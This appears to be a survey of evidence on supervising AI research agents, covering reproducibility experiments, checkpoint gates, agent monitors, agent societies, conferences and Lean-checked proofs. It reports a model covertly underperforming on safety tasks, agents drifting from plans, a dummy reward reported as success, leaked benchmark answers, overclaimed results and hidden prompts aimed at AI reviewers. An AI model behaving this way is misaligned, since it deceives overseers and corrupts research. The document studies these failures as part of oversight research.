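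Even an expert may be unable to tell from the output how hard the agent tried. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Two rates describe whether a supervisor relies on an agent appropriately. One is how often the supervisor adopts the agent's correct advice after starting with a wrong view. The other is how often the supervisor keeps a correct view when the agent's advice is wrong.

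Suppose the agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions about the bicycle study, such as whether a certain wind reading was available on Monday evening. The analyst writes down an answer to each question before seeing the agent's. Both are right on 50 questions and both are wrong on 10. On 20 questions only the agent is right, and on another 20 only the analyst is right. The table shows the results of different ways the analyst could handle the 40 disagreements.

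| When they disagree, the analyst | Agent's answers accepted | Correct advice adopted | Correct view kept | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the right answer | 80 | 90% | 90% | 86 |
| Tosses a coin | 80 | 50% | 50% | 70 |
| Usually picks the wrong answer | 80 | 10% | 10% | 54 |
| Always accepts the agent's answer | 100 | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| Never accepts the agent's answer | 60 | 0% | 100% | 70 |

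An approval rate of 80% can result from very good supervision or from supervision that does harm. Approving everything gives the same number of right answers as ignoring the agent. The 10 questions that both the analyst and the agent got wrong stay wrong in every row, because the analyst has no reason to look at them again.

To measure these rates, researchers have to know the right answers and record people's views before showing them the agent's. The experiments below compare overall results instead, so they can show, for example, that people did worse with AI, but not whether those people accepted bad advice or rejected good advice.

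### Checking published studies with and without ChatGPT

Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven one-day events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published social science paper, look for errors in its code and data, and propose two robustness checks (extra analyses that test whether a result holds under different analytical choices).

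The 33 human-only teams could not use AI, while the 35 AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. Members of the 35 AI-led teams were not supposed to read the paper, the code or the data. They passed the files to ChatGPT, asked it what to do and ran the code it gave them.

| Result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
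| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could affect the paper's claim, such as a mistake in constructing the main variable. Comparing the human-only and AI-assisted teams is most informative for oversight, because both could see everything. The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the human-only teams. The gap was about one major error per team after adjustment for differences between events and teams, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance.

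A small number of teams may account for much of this gap. Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than all the other groups. The reason for the gap is also unclear. Participants became co-authors of the study whatever they found, so some AI-assisted teams may have let ChatGPT do the work to finish early. Others may have trusted it too much, or spent their attention on writing prompts.

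Unaided people were not good at this task either. Across all three groups, the average team missed 85% of the known errors in its paper. The AI-led teams missed 15 percentage points more than the human-only teams.

The AI-led results come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old models. The working paper *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI's first reasoning model was of little use to the teams because it could not process files. In 2026, Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 reproduction tasks from the social sciences, and both agents reproduced a large share of the findings.

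In a smaller experiment with a newer agent, described in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five members of the research team reproduce results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Half of the 50 sessions used Codex running GPT-5.4, and the other half used no AI. Working without AI took 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the others did.

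The agent finished 19 of its 25 sessions without help. In the other six, the help ranged from a minor suggestion to a complete change of direction after the agent made a major error. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified answers to compare the results with, so their experiment measures time saved. It doesn't test whether a person working with a modern agent would notice that a reproduction was wrong, and the AI-assisted teams of 2024 did badly at this.

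### Checkpoints compared with full autonomy

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares two versions of a system that writes social science papers. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and divided the reasoning among the same agents. In the autonomous version, the agents went from question to paper without stopping. The gated version stopped at three points for a person to approve the research question, the identification strategy (the argument that a pattern in the data reflects cause and effect) and the decision to publish. The gated version also used fixed code to prepare the data and calculate the results, while the autonomous version wrote its own.

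Each version ran 100 times, 25 on each of four datasets. Three experts judged the results without being told which version had produced them. They found critical failures in 72% of the autonomous runs and 16% of the gated ones. The main failure was invented or wrong references in 21 autonomous runs and three gated runs, and text that misdescribed the results in 18 autonomous runs and three gated runs.

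Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success when a person at a gate refused to publish a flawed study. The experts judged that 35 of the 100 gated runs lacked a credible identification strategy, so at least 19 runs had this flaw without counting as failures, presumably because someone stopped them. Counting this way is reasonable if the aim is to protect readers, but a gate that refused every paper would have a failure rate of zero. The share of runs with a credible identification strategy avoids this problem, and it was still much higher with the gates and fixed code (65%) than without them (31%).

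One refused study examined whether a rural health insurance scheme in China had reduced inflammation. The question passed the first gate. The method compared rural people with urban people and assumed that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme. A programmed test showed that the groups were already diverging before the scheme began. The language models that reviewed the early drafts noticed this problem but understated it. After several more reviews it became the main objection, and the person at the last gate refused to publish the paper. Stopping it required both a test result that the model could not argue away and a person with the authority to refuse publication.

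Zhu and colleagues ran another experiment, with 20 runs in each condition, to separate the effect of the gates from that of the fixed code. The table shows how many runs failed.

| | With gates | Without gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Thirteen of 40 runs failed with the gates and 21 of 40 without them, but this difference could be due to chance. The fixed code made a larger difference, as 11 of 40 runs failed with it and 23 of 40 without it. The paper's title credits human attention, but the code mattered at least as much in these results. It is unclear why the code helped so much, because mistakes in processing data or running code were the primary failure in only one run of each version in the main experiment. However, each failed run got only one label, so other coding mistakes may not have been counted.

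Zhu and colleagues also give a formula for dividing a supervisor's attention. Suppose an agent produces n candidate results at one stage of a project. The supervisor spends a share λ of their attention on a gate at that stage and the rest on general supervision. A and Z measure how much good each kind of attention does, and χ measures how much trouble each candidate causes. If the trouble falls exponentially as the gate gets more attention, the best share is

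λ = (1/A) ln(χnA/Z)

With χ = 1, A = 4 and Z = 2, the gate should get 58% of the supervisor's attention when there are five candidates and 75% when there are ten. If χnA is no greater than Z, the stage should have no gate. These values are only illustrative. The formula depends on the assumed exponential, but it shows that the case for a gate depends on how many candidates the agent produces and how effective a person is at that stage.

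### When an agent decides to ask

A supervisor can save time by having the system decide when to pause. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a biomedical research system with a semi-autonomous mode, in which one of its agents decides after each cycle of work whether to continue or ask the user. It should pause when findings contradict each other, the same evidence supports rival conclusions, the next steps lead in incompatible directions, a large analysis goes beyond what the user requested, or further work would add little. In the fully autonomous mode, the system works for up to 20 cycles without asking.

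Weidener and colleagues benchmarked only the system's data-analysis agent, so they did not measure what the pauses contribute. The list of triggers is sensible, but an agent that misinterprets a result and detects no contradiction will carry on without asking.

Agents' confidence would be a poor trigger for requesting human help. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly on a corrected version of CORE-Bench, the reproduction benchmark, and asked them after each task how confident they were. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A harness that called for help whenever confidence was low would interrupt the supervisor constantly and still miss many errors.

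### Showing the supervisor where to look

Another approach is to record everything and have a second model point the supervisor to the decisions that matter. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark for such monitors from software projects. In one part, they made 500 changes that altered a program's documented behaviour while its existing tests still passed. In one example, the program scores answers by similarity of meaning, although its documentation requires an exact match. It still reports a score, but that score no longer measures what the documentation describes.

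Another part of the benchmark uses 100 real sessions in which a user objected to something a coding agent had done. The monitor receives only the part of the session before the objection and has to identify the decision that the user should have checked.

Sun and colleagues also wrote a program that organises the records for the monitor. It groups each request in an agent's session with the actions and replies that followed, and links every item to the original record. The program contains no language model, so it can't invent an explanation for what the agent did. With its help, seven of eight models got better at identifying the decision in the real sessions. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.38 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. But no model scored above 0.52, so a supervisor who checked only what the monitor identified would probably miss many important decisions.

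These scores are for models acting as monitors. Sun and colleagues describe five research tasks in which the tool helped guide a user's review, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether people catch more errors when they use the tool. Researchers could test this by giving the same faulty sessions to two groups of reviewers, one with the tool and one without.

### What scientists want to check

In November 2026, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which also develops research agents, published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a report on interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many of the scientists wanted agents to take over slow tasks such as processing large datasets, writing code and documenting procedures. They hoped to spend the time saved on fieldwork, mentoring or new ideas.

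The interviewees wanted to check more than the final answer. Several compared AI-generated answers with the original publications because they worried about subtle mistakes and about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method, and which files it opened. A correct result can still be unusable if the agent read confidential data to get it.

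Ai2 groups the scientists' concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. It concludes that scientists should help decide which tasks agents take on and how agents are evaluated. One proposal is a benchmark, designed with scientists' help, that could test whether an agent overlooks contradictory evidence when it reviews the literature.

Some scientists worried that people would learn less if they relied on AI. An early-career biologist limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if scientists learned nothing from producing it. The interviewees were divided between excitement about the future of their profession and fear for the role of human scientists.

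*From Overload to Insights* (2026) studied an agent that helps scientists analyse complex data. Participants were willing to rely on an agent that cited its sources, described its steps and let them intervene. They used the citations to check whether a source supported a recommendation.

Interviews are a good way to find out what scientists worry about, including problems that a benchmark's designers might not think of, but they can't show whether a safeguard works. A list of citations may reassure people who don't open any of them, and an agent can explain a wrong analysis clearly. The 17 scientists also came from a network that Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so the interviews can't show how common each view is.

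People can even be wrong about their own experience. Brodeur and colleagues later held focus groups with 25 participants from their experiment. Members of the AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but those teams had taken 93 minutes on average to reproduce the results, compared with 82 for the human-only teams. The difference could be due to chance, but the data show no sign of the speed-up they described.

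### The dispute over autonomy

Reed, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics*, argue that a person should direct the research and answer for its results. In their field, no proof checker or test program can settle most questions. A physical model is usually an approximation, and someone has to judge whether it is good enough. The data contain quirks of the apparatus that the agent doesn't know about. Most journals also accept only human authors, so a person has to understand the result well enough to defend it.

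Reed and colleagues do not want the researcher to approve every step. In their experience, agents commonly stop too early or too often. The researcher and the agent agree on the goal and its limits before work starts. The agent makes repeated attempts on its own, and a program it can't change scores each one. The agent needs the researcher's approval for anything irreversible or unsafe, and for major changes to the framework. Separate agents that have not seen the first agent's reasoning check its work. Reed and colleagues tried this framework in six physics projects, but leave precise measurement of its effects to future work.

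The case for full autonomy starts with the cost and limits of human checking. Brodeur and colleagues cite an estimate of $365 to reproduce one economics study. Reproducing the 1,000 papers that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott generated would therefore cost $365,000, and that would not include checking whether the methods were sound. People also miss many errors, as the 2024 teams did, while the best automated checker caught 99% of planted errors in papers with one error each. The papers and errors were different, so the results are not directly comparable. Agents given public benchmarks but no step-by-step guidance have beaten experienced researchers at reducing bad behaviour in language models. If a researcher can define success in advance and a program can test for it, waiting for human approval may delay the work with little benefit.

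Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents can make people worse at supervising. An agent asks for approval so often that its user stops reading the requests. It also produces plans, actions and messages faster than anyone can review them, so the user resorts to shortcuts. In studies they cite, some experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan, and other users took citations as a sign of accuracy.

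Over time, people who hand over their work also lose practice. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does on its own, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. If an agent needs no help in 19 of 25 sessions, its supervisor gets little practice for the other six.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend supporting human supervisors rather than leaving supervision to machines. They want developers to add pauses at important points and help users regain an overview of what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate supervisors, train them to notice fatigue, and preserve their skills in the work they supervise.

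Much of their evidence comes from other kinds of work, such as programming and essay writing, so the size of the effect in research is uncertain. Their argument about attention and trust fits the finding that AI-assisted teams detected fewer major errors. That finding can't be evidence of lost skill, because each event lasted only a day.

The two sides partly agree. Reed and colleagues let agents work alone for long periods once there is a fixed way to score the results, and even a fully autonomous system needs someone to define success. They differ most on who should accept a result that no program can test. In the bicycle study, the forecast can be checked against next month's hires, so an analyst's approval would add little. But the claim that wind keeps cyclists at home could pass every automated check and still be wrong, because rain could explain the same data. A person who knows how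 weather affects cycling could catch this. For such claims, the evidence favours keeping a person involved, but at a few points where they can see the underlying work and still stop it.

### Requiring authors to understand their papers

Some academic institutions now check whether authors understand what they submit. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027 that require each submission to include a video of an author explaining the work. The programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it. The rules allow authors and reviewers to use AI, but they limit each author to five papers and make submissions public under the authors' names.

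The rule shifts some of the work of checking back to the author. An author who has to explain a proof on camera has a reason to work through it, and may find a gap while doing so. Public submissions also put the author's reputation at risk if the proof is wrong. But an author can understand an argument well and still miss a mistake in it, or rehearse an explanation that an AI model wrote. A video is also easier to fake for a reviewer from another field than for a specialist audience. The conference has not measured how often sound and unsound papers would pass this test, so it is hard to say how much a good video should raise confidence in the result.

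In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported a similar proposal for hiring. A group of theory faculty had urged hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A committee can ask follow-up questions, which a recorded video doesn't allow. Questioning candidates also takes more of the experts' time, so it suits a short list of candidates better than the 1,665 submissions on STOC's public list in November.

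## Observation of many agents doing research

Benchmarks give every agent the same task and examine the work it hands in. They can't show what happens when agents read each other's papers, choose their own topics and develop habits that nobody planned. Suppose one agent posts a weather file with the dates off by one day, and thirty others build their bicycle forecasts on it. Tests of each agent alone would miss both the spread of this error and any custom of checking shared files that might have stopped it.

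Observation usually lacks controls. If one laboratory's agents write more careful papers than another's, the reason could be the model, the instructions, the topic or the people in charge. Observers also have no list of right answers, so they can count the errors that agents correct but not the ones that nobody notices.

### A Society of AI Scientists

In *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues describe 936 agents that shared a preprint server for twelve weeks. The project came from alphaXiv, a company that runs a website for discussing scientific papers, and from researchers at MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and many other institutions. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) gives a detailed account of the project.

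The study started with one laboratory and grew to five, then 35. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents wrote 936 studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Their subjects ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical studies, according to Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew-language magazine *Hayadan*.

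Most experiments trained or examined open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so others could check the results by running code. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. Agents audited headline findings by recalculating them from these files, and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence that the reports matched the saved results, but not that the code that produced those results was correct.

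Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections without being required to, often within hours of posting a headline result. These corrections could cover most of the errors the agents made or only a few of them.

Only 22.6% of all the studies supported their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. The agents were evidently willing to report failures, but this doesn't show that their positive findings were right. If their tests had 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a 22.6% share of positive results would mean that about 23% of the hypotheses were true and 83% of the positive findings were correct. If bias also turned 10% of the otherwise negative results into positive ones, only 12% of the hypotheses would be true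 and 44% of the positive findings correct.

Agents rarely built long chains of work on each other's findings. Their citation chains were no deeper than chance would predict, which probably limited how far errors could spread. But in controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. If the leader's score was due to luck, sharing it would mislead many agents.

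### The agents' journal

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, with agents as editors and referees. Its 1,408 reviews cost $52.65 in total, less than four cents each. The referees read only the text of each submission.

These referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The editor concluded that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". The objection may still have been accurate, since disclosing a weakness does not remove it. But the referees were little help in deciding which papers to believe. They passed six corrected drafts and five broken ones, so their approval would raise the odds that a draft was a corrected one by a factor of only 1.2. With so few drafts, the true factor could be as high as about 3.

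An accident then provided a test of a different method. When the referees stopped because the journal had run out of credit, the agent editor read the code of three submissions in the queue. Within 15 minutes it had found a gap between the code and the paper's claim in all three:

- a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key;
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover;
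- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The editor posted a warning about errors in other papers, and 100 seconds later another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant. The warning prompted the agent to check its own work, an effect that a benchmark testing one agent at a time would not have detected.

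Three submissions are a very small sample, and they were not the drafts that the text-only referees had judged. Maier mentions no test of the editor on sound code, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. Still, no referee could have found these problems in text that omitted them. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) similarly concludes that an automated reviewer can't be trusted on its own, and used reviewers with access to the agents' files to identify three kinds of failure.

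Human researchers' code often differs from their papers too. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) used a language-model agent to compare 100 randomly chosen conference papers with their code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers with retrievable code, a median of seven per paper. Eleven machine-learning researchers examined 120 of these discrepancies and judged only 1.7% incorrect. Only 8% of the papers had code that the agent could find for every result it traced. Discrepancies between paper and code in all three agent submissions are therefore not evidence that agents are worse than people, although each of these three discrepancies undermined the main claim.

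The journal also tested whether its referees' criticisms were right. A guest editor wrote scripts to test 276 of them on the submissions' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's headline conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). Some of the others may have been valid without affecting that conclusion. An author who acted only on the major criticisms would have missed 24 of the 101 that overturned a conclusion. Text-only reviews can thus be an easy way to find objections worth testing, even if their verdicts are unreliable.

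All 21 configurations of text-only judges tested failed a basic check using text with its words scrambled. Many agents also ran on the same families of models and missed the same things. Mixing the reviewers can reduce this problem. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, describes MoltJournal, whose software draws review panels from different model families where possible. Agents there earn the right to publish by writing reviews that an editor considers adequate.

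### Null results that agents misread

The society's agents interpreted results less reliably than they calculated them. In 68% of 552 abstracts that reported null results, the agents treated a result that was not statistically significant as proof that there was no effect.

Suppose adding wind speed reduces the bicycle forecast's error by 5 hires, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 25 to an increase of 15. The result is not significant, but the true improvement could still be large enough for the operator to want it. An agent that reports "wind speed does not help" has therefore drawn the wrong conclusion, even though its calculations are correct.

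A null result is stronger evidence of no effect when the study has more power. If there is a 50% chance that an effect exists, a null result from a study with 20% power raises the chance that there is no effect to only 54%, compared with 83% for a study with 80% power. To support a claim of no effect, the agent should decide in advance what size of effect would matter, then show that the confidence interval excludes it.

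This mistake affects a large part of the society's work, because most of its studies did not support their main hypothesis. Agents also mistook equipment faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A ledger would not reveal the problem, because it would correctly link every point on that graph to a file.

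### Comparison with human papers

Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 agent papers with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a ten-point scale, with author information removed. The agent papers scored 2.08 points higher on how well their claims fitted the evidence, 2.01 higher on experimental rigour and 1.27 higher on the detail given for reproducing the work. The human papers scored 0.39 higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance.

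Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents had produced more rigorous research than humans. But Maier notes that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured pipeline for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly, but not significantly, below the human ones. The pipeline plausibly explains the first laboratory's success, but the laboratory may have differed in other ways.

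The judges could not check rigour directly either, because they saw no code. Agents misread 68% of null results, and the agent journal found that about three-quarters of its submissions overclaimed, so the judges' high scores for well-supported claims are hard to explain. Human preprints may be even worse, or the judging models may have rewarded cautious wording.

A second comparison relied less on overall impressions. The agents' most popular topic was continual learning, which means training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 agent studies on this topic with 166 papers accepted at major conferences in 2025 and 2026. Of the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76% of the human papers and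 11% of the agent studies. Most agents instead diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves.

This comparison favours the humans, because conferences select papers partly for novelty and nobody had selected the agents' studies. Its result is still consistent with InnovationEval, where agents also struggled to invent a method.

### A smaller community with controls

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) compares a small research community with other systems on the same questions. The community's environment, Station, has six agents running on three models. Each agent chooses its own direction, runs experiments and publishes papers for the others to read.

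The questions came from three published machine-learning papers. One question was whether a game-playing program forms internal plans. The agents had no internet access and did not receive the papers' findings. Du and Chung divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts and counted a part as recovered if the agents reported it with supporting evidence. Station recovered 62.7% of the parts on average, while a multi-agent version of Codex recovered 15.4% and three configurations of the AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%. All the systems had similar amounts of time for experiments.

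Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep agents from giving up on hard questions. A supervising agent kept each of the other agents on its chosen direction for a minimum period, and every agent regularly had to assess whether its work would interest human researchers. Removing both mechanisms lowered recovery on the game-playing question from 75.8% to 57.9%. The other systems recovered at most 19.2% on that question, so most of Station's lead must have another cause, such as its mix of models or the way its agents share findings.

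Station's score counts the true findings in a report but does not subtract points for false ones, so it measures capability more than credibility. Its agents also spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers would find uninteresting or unpromising.

Researchers could use similar communities to test ways of organising science. *A Society of Researchers* (2026) proposes agent communities with adjustable rules for funding, review and reputation. Two copies of a community could work on the same questions, one with referees that read only the text and one with referees that run the code. Researchers could plant known errors in both copies to see which kind of review stops more of them.

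### The Agents4Science conference

Agents4Science, a virtual conference held on October 22, 2025, provides an earlier and more varied sample of agents' work. It required each paper's main author to be an AI system. Its guidance allowed people to offer ideas, check outputs and give feedback, but the AI was supposed to write the code and text and make the figures.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three language models reviewed each complete paper. Human experts then assessed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

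Authors stated how much of each stage the AI had done. It had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of complete submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that better papers tended to involve more human work, but with only 48 accepted papers, the difference could be due to chance. The AI had done more than half of the work at every stage in almost the same share of submitted papers (56.7%) and accepted ones (55.3%). People contributed most to hypotheses and experimental design, and left more of the analysis and writing to the AI.

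About 56% of the papers had at least one reference that an automated search could not match. Some of these references may have been real but hard to find. Authors also said that the models overstated weak results and wrote faulty code. Two papers contained hidden instructions or similar attempts to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the conference rejected both.

The AI reviewers disagreed about the papers' quality. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. On the papers that people also assessed, Gemini's scores differed from the human scores by 2.73 points on average, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that its experiments were unfinished or that it reported only the positive results.

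One accepted study examined San Francisco's decision to waive car-towing fees for people on low incomes. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* reports that the AI kept giving the wrong start date for the policy, and that the economist Min Min Fong discovered the error by checking the original source. In a study of a policy's effects, a wrong start date can cause data from before the change to be counted as data from after it.

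Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, found the papers she saw technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She warned that an AI's technical skill can "mask poor scientific judgment".

*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) paired 390 AI-written papers, 247 of them from the Agents4Science conference, with human-written papers on similar problems. It measured six patterns that can make a paper's reasoning hard to follow, such as citing earlier work without explaining how it relates to the argument, or giving tables of results without a concrete example. These measures identified the AI-written paper in 85.9% of pairs, while AI reviewers that read the full text identified it in at most 68.5%.

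All the human papers had been accepted at leading venues, so some of the difference may reflect quality rather than AI authorship. When Oh and colleagues told a model which patterns to remove, its scores improved but the reasoning did not. Revision worked better when another step checked each change against the experiment records.

### Four attempts and six ways to fail

Conference submissions leave out most of the projects that failed earlier. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) documents four attempts to go from an idea to a finished paper, three of which failed. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro generated and planned the projects, and Claude Code carried them out. Trehan and Chopra chose the four ideas after seeking advice from people who had written related papers.

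The first failed project was about teaching agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. Claude Code kept returning to an outdated version of the game's software, even after instructions to use another. It also wrote a simplified program that it described as a "prototype" not expected to play well.

Another project combined a model of an uncertain environment with a new planning method. Training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so Claude Code replaced the planning method, the project's main idea, with a simpler one. A separate agent that evaluated the output noticed the change. The experiment would have failed anyway, because the test was so easy that both the new program and the old one got nearly perfect results.

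The third failed project tried to train a model of an environment on the image features that matter to another AI model, without reproducing every pixel. The plan used fixed data, although the chosen method has to collect new data as it learns. The agent reported success even though the program had produced only a dummy reward signal.

The successful project studied why a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) works poorly. The Agents4Science conference accepted the paper, which also passed its code check. People had noticed faulty output that the evaluating agent missed, and had toned down the paper's claims.

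Trehan and Chopra sorted the problems into six types. The table compares them with evidence from newer models.

| Type of failure | Example from the four attempts | Newer evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for familiar methods | Returning to outdated Hanabi software | An alloy-design agent without a written prior mostly proposed variants of a well-known alloy |
| Drift from the plan | Replacing the planning method when training was slow | Agents narrowed the task without permission in 21 of 64 runs in *Into the Unknown* |
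| Loss of memory and context | Ignoring planned settings and misusing functions written earlier | No direct test |
| Excessive optimism | Reporting success with a dummy reward | The agent journal found overclaiming in about three-quarters of submissions |
| Too little knowledge of the field | Continuing when the older method scored 95% below its known level | Agents in the society mistook rate-limit errors for a finding |
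| Poor scientific judgment | Choosing a test that was too easy to distinguish the methods | Station's agents pursued unpromising directions |

Several studies with different models provide strong evidence that agents still drift from their plans and overstate their results. In *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), for example, human researchers added statistical tests to an agent's paper and changed its claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another to say that it performs "on par". They also removed citations that did not support the text. But newer agents do report failures, as the society's many negative results show. Their optimism now seems to affect how much they conclude from a result more than whether they admit a failed experiment.

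Poor judgment also persists on open questions. In their shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues found that agents misjudged what publishable research requires and responded uncreatively to weaknesses in their research designs. But on TasteVal's tasks, where every submission receives a score, the best model chose experiments more efficiently than experts did. Agents' judgment therefore seems to depend heavily on whether they get reliable feedback.

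The evidence that agents favour familiar methods and lack knowledge of the field is weaker. The alloy agent was not told to avoid well-known alloys, so its behaviour is less serious than going against an explicit request. The rate-limit mistake is a single case, and careless checking could explain it just as well as ignorance.

Loss of memory is the hardest type to assess. According to AI as Normal Technology, the agents in the shadow evaluations ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to request AI reviews and how long the paper could be. They may have lost track of the rules during six days of work, or still had them available but given them too little weight. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by repeating the rules at regular intervals in half of the runs. Trehan and Chopra could not make such comparisons because they ran no ablations and had only four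 projects.

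## Case reports of results checked by proof, computation or laboratory work

Some results allow a stricter test than a conference reviewer's judgment of whether a paper looks sound. A program can check a proof step by step, or someone can make a molecule and measure it. These tests still usually leave part of the claim unchecked.

### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

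About 45% of the manuscripts came with code for the proof checker Lean, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's blog post. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none.

A Lean user writes a statement in a formal language and then builds a proof from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows the rules and that the last step is exactly the statement. Lecture notes from MIT describe the kernel as the only component that people have to trust. A language model can search for the proof by any method, even an unreliable one, because the kernel rejects a proof with a bad step. If the model writes x − y where the argument requires y − x, the next step won't follow.

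The kernel can have a bug that lets it accept an invalid proof, and Lean has had one. A more ordinary problem is that Lean's "sorry" keyword lets an author leave a gap in a proof. Anyone relying on the code should confirm that it contains no such gaps and adds no axioms.

Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Xena blogger to look at it. His computer ran out of memory, and he could confirm that the code compiled only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

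### Why people still have to read the statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but leaves out the condition that a, b and c are positive. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but nobody can prove it because it is false.

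A mistake that makes the statement too weak is more dangerous. If the formal version covered only exponents divisible by 4, it would be true and fairly easy to prove, since Fermat proved the case n = 4. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would think the whole theorem had been proved.

Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result.

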